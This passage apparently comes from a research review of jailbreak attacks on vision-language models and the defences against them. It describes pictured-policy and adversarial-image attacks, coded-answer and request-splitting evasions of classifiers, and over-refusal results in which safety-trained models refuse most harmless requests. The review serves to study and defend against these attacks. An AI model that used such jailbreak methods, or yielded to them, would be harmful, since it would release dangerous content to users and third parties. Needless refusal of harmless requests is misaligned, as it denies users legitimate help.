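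The few visual neurons did not have this general role. Suppressing them lowered refusals by as much as 40 points on pictures like those used to find them, but by no more than 6.3 points on new ones. With the neutral message, the effect on refusals ranged from a 6.9-point fall to a 24-point rise. These neurons may respond to quirks of particular image collections, since one collection supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures in the search.

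Li and colleagues also conclude that visual safety is spread over at least 50 directions in a model's internal space, compared with about five for text. Their figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B don't support so sharp a contrast. Removing the most important visual direction lowered refusals by 30 points, compared with 5 for a random direction, a net effect of 25 points. Removing 50 directions had a net effect of 28 points, so one direction accounts for nearly all of the effect. For text, removing up to 100 directions never lowered refusals by more than 5 points beyond chance, which leaves very little effect to attribute to particular directions.

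On some models, suppressing the text neurons mostly removed stock refusal phrases without changing the decision to refuse.

Yu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from tests on two models that take text, images and audio. For each medium, they listed the neurons that were especially active for harmful requests and removed those also active for harmless ones. They then kept the neurons that appeared on all three lists. Suppressing these neurons raised the attack success rate on a test with images from 29.7% to 52.1% on the Qwen model and from 33.7% to 50.5% on VITA. Suppressing the same number of random neurons changed the rate by about one point. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) likewise reports moderate overlap between the safety neurons for text and image risks. *One Anchor for All* (2026) uses neurons that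 respond to both to extend English-only safety training to images and other languages.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues counted a neuron only if changing it alone measurably changed refusal. Yu and colleagues suppressed many neurons together, so they could detect a mechanism in which each neuron contributes a little. Their harmful examples also combined images with text, which may have involved neurons that respond to the wording. On balance, the evidence favours a partly shared mechanism that harmful scenes trigger less reliably than harmful words.

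### How an image shifts the model's internal state

D'Incà and colleagues found a possible reason why images trigger refusal unreliably. They computed a refusal direction from text alone by subtracting a model's average internal vector for accepted requests from its average for refused ones. Strengthening this direction in most layers made three vision-language models refuse harmful images more often than harmless ones, so the direction also applies to images.

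But it did not separate the two kinds of image well. At one layer of Gemma 3, the intervention made the model refuse 96.4% of harmless images. The researchers traced this to a component that appears in the internal vectors whenever there is an image and that happens to point along the refusal direction. They estimated it by averaging the vectors for randomly coloured images, then subtracted it:

h′ = h − μ

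where h is the vector for a given input and μ is the average for the coloured images. Harmful and harmless pictures then separated much more clearly. The safety information was present but hidden behind the model's general response to seeing an image. This fits the finding that even a blank image can make a model stricter or more permissive.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that models also give too little attention to dangerous parts of an image. They read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B to requests with harmless wording. In 37% of them the model seemed to overlook the danger in the picture, and in 63% it responded to the relevant object, such as a gun, without treating it as a risk. In the layers most involved in refusing, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to the text, while harmful parts of images received 2.98% of the attention to the image. These shares are hard to compare,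 because a single word makes up a larger part of a short prompt than a small object does of a picture. An object that covers 3% of an image would get about 3% of the attention if the model spread its attention evenly.

Their intervention is better evidence. They took the difference between the internal vectors for harmful text and those for risky images the model had failed to refuse, and added it to the model's activity as it processed such images. Adding it at layers just before the refusal layers made the model much more likely to refuse risky images and had a smaller effect on harmless ones. The refusal mechanism therefore still works for images if something activates it.

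Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that models can recognise a harmful request and still fail to refuse it. They wrote the requests in plain text and added images, which avoids the ambiguity of pairing a harmful image with an innocent question. In three older vision-language models, the internal vectors for harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks formed three distinct groups. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings.

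They then defined a jailbreak direction d, which points from the average refused request to the average successful one, and measured how far adding an image moved the model along it:

s = (h_image − h_text) · d

Here h_image and h_text are the model's internal vectors for the same request with and without the image, and d has length one. The shift s was larger for jailbreaks than for refusals and close to zero for harmless requests. Both s and the attack success rate grew as the researchers made a noisy picture of a harmful scene clearer.

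Some of this follows from the method. Wei and colleagues sorted the requests by how the model answered and read its internal state just before the answer, when that state would be expected to show whether a refusal is coming. The separation between harmless requests and jailbreaks is more informative because the model answered both. It suggests that the model still distinguished them, although the researchers detected the safety warnings by keyword, and a model might add such warnings routinely.

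This account and the one from Xiao and colleagues apply to different inputs. The model can recognise the words of a typed harmful request, so if a jailbreak works, the image probably disrupted the step from recognition to refusal. When a harmless question is paired with an image of a dangerous scene, the model can fail to recognise the harm.

A pictured policy falls between the two, because its harmful content is in words but the words are in the image. Li and colleagues found that models refused pictures of words more often than harmful scenes. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, found the reverse in older VLMs that they had trained, using text alone, to stop giving certain harmful answers. Harmful pictures then succeeded only 0.4% of the time, but showing the request as a picture of text brought back 58% to 69% of the suppressed behaviours. They also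 report a 19.2% success rate for pictures of text before they applied their own fix, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Part of the contrast could arise because a scene does not spell out a request, so a model that fails to understand the scene would appear safe.

### Filters and lists of forbidden patterns

A filter that checks only the typed message will miss a harmful request written in a picture. This problem doesn't arise from images being continuous inputs, and an operator can deal with it by transcribing the picture and running the same filter on the transcript. When an attack uses an adversarial image, the request is usually still in the typed message, where the filter can check it.

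A VLM answers in text, whatever the input was. Qi and colleagues measured the effect of their adversarial images with Perspective API and Detoxify, two ordinary programs that score text for toxicity, without giving them the images. An output classifier can likewise check a VLM's answer without processing the image. It can still miss a harmful answer, for example if the attacker asks for disguised spelling, but that problem is the same whether the request is typed or shown in an image.

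The continuity of image inputs can also make an attack fragile, so an operator can try compressing, resizing or otherwise re-encoding every image before it reaches the model. Qi and colleagues added noise to their attack images and had an image generator restore them, which removed most of the toxicity the attack had added in most settings. They warn that attackers who expect this step may find ways around it. Re-encoding would not stop a policy written out in an image, because the words would still be legible.

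The last premise, that nobody can list the forbidden patterns, is true of exact pixel patterns. Changing each value in a 224-by-224 image by at most one level gives about 10^72,000 variants that look identical to a person. A looser rule that matched all of them could also match the ordinary photograph the attacker started from.

Lists of known prompts don't work well against policy-based jailbreaks either. If 40 words in a false policy can each be any of three synonyms, the policy has 3^40, or about 10^19, versions before anyone changes its structure, and a list would miss most of them. But these versions all have a similar meaning, so a classifier trained on some of them has a reasonable chance of recognising others. Two adversarial images can have the same effect on a model without resembling each other in any way a person could describe. This difference is a stronger argument than the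 number of variants for thinking that continuous inputs are hard to police.

### Continuity and neglect of a second channel

Image inputs are usually both continuous and thinly covered by safety training, but either property can occur without the other. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt got requests past GPT-4 by writing them in Base64, which is discrete text that safety training had apparently not covered. Fort's attacks used continuous vectors in models that took only text, so there was no second input channel that developers could have neglected.

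More training data could narrow the gap that comes from neglect. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,400 examples, half of them requests that were harmful only in combination with an image. Safe answers on a separate test of such requests rose from 26.3% to 69.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.2% to 7.0%. The improvement took little data and added few refusals, which suggests that the original weakness came largely from missing examples.

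Training models on adversarial images gives only limited protection. In the study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, classifiers trained this way were usually the hardest to fool, but they too became easier to attack as images got larger. Qi and colleagues say that such training takes a lot of computing power for large language models and is designed for attacks that make only small changes to an input, a limit that jailbreakers don't have to respect.

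A policy shown as an image mostly exploits the second channel, since it relies on legible words. It is also one of the easier attacks to train against, because a developer can automatically turn existing text examples into images in any number of fonts and layouts, whereas harmful photographs are difficult to collect. Adversarial images are harder to train against, because anyone with the retrained model's weights can search for new ones.

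## Defences that cover both text and images

Developers can screen an input before it reaches the model, train the model to refuse harmful requests in any form, or check the model's output. The table shows how each defence should handle a typed policy-based jailbreak, the same jailbreak shown as an image, and an adversarial image sent with a typed harmful request. Nobody appears to have tested all these combinations, so most entries are inferences from how the defences work.

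| Defence | Typed policy | Pictured policy | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition and a text filter | If the filter recognises it | Same, if the software can read it | Only through the typed request |
| Re-encoding or added noise | No | No, if still legible | Often, unless the attacker prepared for it |
| Certified smoothing of images | No | No | Only very small changes |
| Safety training with images | Often | Often | Unreliable |
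| Classifier that checks only the answer | Yes, unless the answer is in code | Same | Same |
| Classifier that checks request and answer | Yes, including many coded answers | Depends on whether it can process images | Yes, if the typed request and answer are plain |

### Transcribing the picture first

An operator can apply a text filter to a picture by first running text recognition software to transcribe any words in it. The filter then checks a clearly printed policy as it would a typed one, and makes the same mistakes. It needs to check the transcript and the typed message together, because an attack like FigStep splits the task between them, and neither part alone may look like a complete harmful request.

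Transcription fails when the harmful meaning isn't in the words. The replaced-object attack by Azulay and colleagues contains no harmful text to transcribe. In their replaced-word attack, the software would transcribe only the harmless word, while the VLM infers the original from its surroundings. An adversarial image may contain no words at all, although the filter can still check the request typed beside it.

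Asking the VLM itself to transcribe the image is a weaker defence than using a separate filter. One of the five safety instructions that Yousaf and colleagues tried was to transcribe the image, state the full request and decide whether it could help someone cause harm. Even with the best of the five, more than a fifth of FigStep attacks succeeded on each of the two models tested. With a separate filter, the attacker's image can influence the decision only through the transcript.

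### Re-encoding and noise

Re-encoding an image or adding slight noise can disrupt an adversarial pattern, unless the attacker prepared for it. However, any policy text in the image stays legible. Heavy blur stopped many of the image-based jailbreaks that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested, but it would also stop a model from reading receipts and screenshots.

### What certified smoothing guarantees

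Randomised smoothing has a mathematical guarantee, but only against small changes. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority decision. The decision must have fixed options, such as refusing or complying, because free-form answers have no obvious majority.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the model refuses a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The majority decision is then certain to remain a refusal for every image within a distance

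R = σ z(p)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a large majority in one must still be a majority in the other.

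The guaranteed distance is small in practice. For example, a 224-by-224 colour image might have pixel values from 0 to 1 and be tested with noise of σ = 0.25. If the model refuses all 100 noisy copies, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, so R = 0.25 × 1.50 = 0.375. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, this is a change of about a quarter of one brightness level per value. An attacker who changes every value by eight levels moves the image about 32 times as far. The operator also has to run the model 100 times, and the noise (about 64 brightness levels) would make small print hard to read.

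The guarantee also does not show that the original decision was right. If a model complies with a pictured policy, smoothing may guarantee that it also complies with slightly altered versions of the picture. Smoothing an image leaves typed text unchanged. Similar methods for text take a vote over copies of the prompt with randomly changed characters, but those changes should disrupt a finely tuned suffix much more than a readable policy.

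### Safety training and over-refusal

Developers can add harmful requests with images to a model's safety training. Yousaf and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on LLaVA-CoT. VLGuard trains on safety examples without written reasoning, while MSR-Align and Think-in-Safety use reasoning written by other, often stronger, models. In the researchers' method, LLaVA-CoT writes its own training examples. For each harmful request, it drafts its reasoning, revises the draft to identify the harm, and writes a refusal. For harmless requests, the training data contains the model's ordinary answers.

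The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over FigStep and a second jailbreak test, and the over-refusal rate on two sets of harmless requests. All figures are percentages.

| Version of LLaVA-CoT | ASR | Over-refusal, MMSafetyAware | Over-refusal, MossBench | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 45.1 | 16.3 | 30.7 |
| VLGuard | 0.5 | 99.8 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
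| MSR-Align | 11.7 | 73.9 | 45.3 | 59.6 |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8 | 82.0 | 61.3 | 71.7 |
| Self-written examples | 1.7 | 57.5 | 54.3 | 55.9 |

The paper's text gives VLGuard's over-refusal rate as 97.4%, but its results table gives 93.2%, which matches the average of the two test sets. Either way, a model that refuses nearly everything that looks risky has not learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

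The researchers' own method has the best balance between ASR and over-refusal in the table, but it still raised average over-refusal by 25 percentage points over the original model and more than tripled over-refusal on MossBench. Most of its advantage over Think-in-Safety comes from MMSafetyAware. On R1-OneVision, the other model tested, its ASR was twice that of Think-in-Safety (2.6% against 1.3%), but its over-refusal was lower (58.7% against 69.5%).

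These rates are much higher than ordinary users would encounter, because the test sets consist of harmless requests that look dangerous. One request pairs a photograph of a basketball game with the word "Shoot!!" and asks whether the sentence is safe. The model trained with Think-in-Safety refused to answer. This problem doesn't show up in general benchmarks. The trained model scored 61.1% on five tests of visual question answering and reasoning, almost the same as the original model's 61.5%.

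Harmless words in a picture can also trigger refusals. When Yousaf and colleagues put harmless but risky-sounding prompts on a white background, the original LLaVA-CoT refused 25.2% of them. The rate rose to 52.8% after training on Think-in-Safety and to 34.6% after training on self-written examples. Training on self-written examples also raised the refusal rate from 17.0% to 71.8% for harmless requests with an image that discouraged harm, such as one with a prohibition sign. A company that uses a VLM to read safety notices or workplace rules could therefore find it less useful after this training.

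The training worked well on pictures of text. FigStep's success rate fell from 81.2% to 2.0% with self-written examples and to zero with VLGuard. Similar training would therefore probably help against a policy shown as an image. Protection was weaker on BeaverTails-V, another set of harmful requests with images, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 61.8% to 30.0%.

### Training on plain text and testing on mirrored text

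A model can learn to refuse one kind of picture without learning to refuse close variants. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (Weng, Lu et al., 2025) tested models on FigStep and on an attack that mirrors the pictured text and adds a fictional scenario. The table shows the percentage of safe responses, so higher is better.

| Model | FigStep | Mirrored text with fiction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 1.9 |
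| SafeWork-R1-7B | 93.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Think-in-Safety | 76.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with MSR-Align | 99.6 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Think-Reflect-Revise | 99.8 | 97.0 |

MSR-Align made the Qwen model almost completely safe on FigStep, but nearly half of the mirrored attacks still succeeded. The fiction may have caused some of the difference. Either way, a high score on plain text in images is poor evidence that a model will resist a policy in an image that also uses role-play, as the full version of Policy Puppetry does.

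Weng and colleagues propose training a model to write an answer, review it against a written safety policy and then revise it. They reason that harm is often easier to recognise in the answer than in a disguised request. The method raised the average share of safe responses over five tests from 42.8% to 87.7%. With the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, however, only 80.5% of responses to mirrored text were safe. The first draft can still contain the harmful answer, so an operator has to withhold it from the user until the review is complete.

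Training is a less dependable defence against adversarial images. None of the jailbreak tests in these two comparisons used optimised pixels, and anyone with the retrained weights can search for a new adversarial image.

### Classifiers that check the answer

An output classifier can apply the same check whether the request came as text or as an image. Azulay and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a small guard model, on answers to their picture ciphers. It flagged most of the answers that complied and few of the refusals.

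The guard missed some harmful answers. Azulay and colleagues attribute this partly to the guard's small size and partly to errors by their own judges, which may have labelled some harmless answers as compliant. The test was also fairly easy, because the attack had the VLM write out the decoded request before answering, so the guard could read it in plain words. The published test covers only the cipher attack and leaves out partial answers and misunderstandings, so it doesn't show how well the guard would handle less explicit harm.

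Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on classifiers of this kind. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system that checks prompts and answers separately, trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this first generation reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

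Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless when read without the prompt. These disguises often made the answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions without a disguise, and 32.3% and 49% with two different disguises. The gap between the two disguised scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

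Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the request. To reduce the cost, the final version first uses a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the protected model's internal vectors:

s = w · h + b

Here h contains the internal vectors from all layers at one point in the conversation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed h. If the probe's score is high, a second classifier scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. About 5.5% of traffic reached this second stage.

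The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
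| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is clear, since the final system adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% listed in the table for the older design.

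### What changes when the request is a picture

Cunningham and colleagues' main results include no image inputs, so they cannot show how well the system handles a policy presented as an image. A classifier that checks only the answer doesn't need to process the image, but an exchange classifier does, at least when the image contains the key to a coded answer. Without the image, it would have the same weakness as the classifiers it replaced.

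The probe should respond to images to some extent, because images affect the vectors it scores. But D'Incà and colleagues found that the mere presence of an image shifts a model's internal vectors along the direction linked to refusal, which could also disturb a probe trained mostly on text. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. This argument is weaker for adversarial images, which work by changing those representations, though attackers on a closed model would have to make those changes without access to the weights of either the model or the probe.

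The classifiers also cover only certain subjects. The tests by Cunningham and colleagues covered weapons of mass destruction, while HiddenLayer claims that Policy Puppetry can extract any kind of harmful content. A weapons classifier would correctly not flag a policy prompt about insurance fraud, for example, leaving the model's refusal training to block it.

Anthropic has since added a check by the model itself, which *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the final classifier system refuses, so the method is better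 suited to choosing conversations for review than to blocking answers. Because the check runs after the response, it also can't stop the first harmful answer by itself.

Self-assessment may have an advantage with images, since the model has already processed everything in the conversation. But the attack is still in the conversation, so an adversarial image that weakened a refusal might also distort the assessment, and a false policy might still seem authoritative. The headline figures don't separate conversations with images from those without, so it is unclear how much this matters.

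A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a gap in filter coverage that lasted 11 months. That gap concerned which users the filters covered, not images, but an image channel without a filter would leave a similar gap.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Testing a defence against old attacks shows whether it stops those attacks. Once the defence is in use, attackers can see which attempts fail, change their approach and keep whatever works. The attacks a company meets after release will therefore differ from those in its test set and concentrate where the defence is weakest.

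Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks a known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence that Anthropic has addressed that technique, but little evidence about how well the classifier would block the next one. For instance, in tests by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, attack wording tuned for images succeeded in images about four times as often as wording tuned for text.

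A defence can also appear to work because it stops the attacker's search from finding attacks that would still succeed. For example, Rando and colleagues had to work around Chameleon's image conversion, which blocks gradients, before they could break the 7-billion-parameter model. The model would have appeared safe in a test that used only the standard search.

In a better test, skilled people get a description of the defence and can try repeatedly to break it, and the researchers report how much effort they needed. Cunningham and colleagues come close to this. Their testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers in the programme found no such jailbreak for the earlier two-stage system either, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for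 it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The result for the final system is therefore strong evidence that it is hard to break, but weaker evidence that nobody can break it.

Most research on defences for images has not reached this standard. Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method against attackers who adapt to it, so their 1.7% ASR is best read as a result for existing attacks.

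### What developers disclose about image safeguards

Developers' 2026 documents, such as those for Gemma 4 and GPT-6 Astra, indicate that the developers test image inputs, but give few details for comparing safeguards across text and images. To assess defences against policy-based jailbreaks presented as images, readers would need refusal rates for the same requests in text and image form, over-refusal rates for harmless images of text, and a statement of whether the classifiers process images.

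It also matters whether a developer tested the model alone or with its classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A jailbreak could therefore fail on Fable and succeed on Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations. In the June 2026 system card for the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic describes classifiers that pass flagged cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, and acknowledges that they are extremely difficult but possible to break.

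In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. The finding isn't about images, but it is directly relevant to policy-based jailbreaks because a false policy makes this kind of claim. It suggests that newer models do not automatically get better at doubting such claims, so developers need to keep testing how models respond to them in both images and text.
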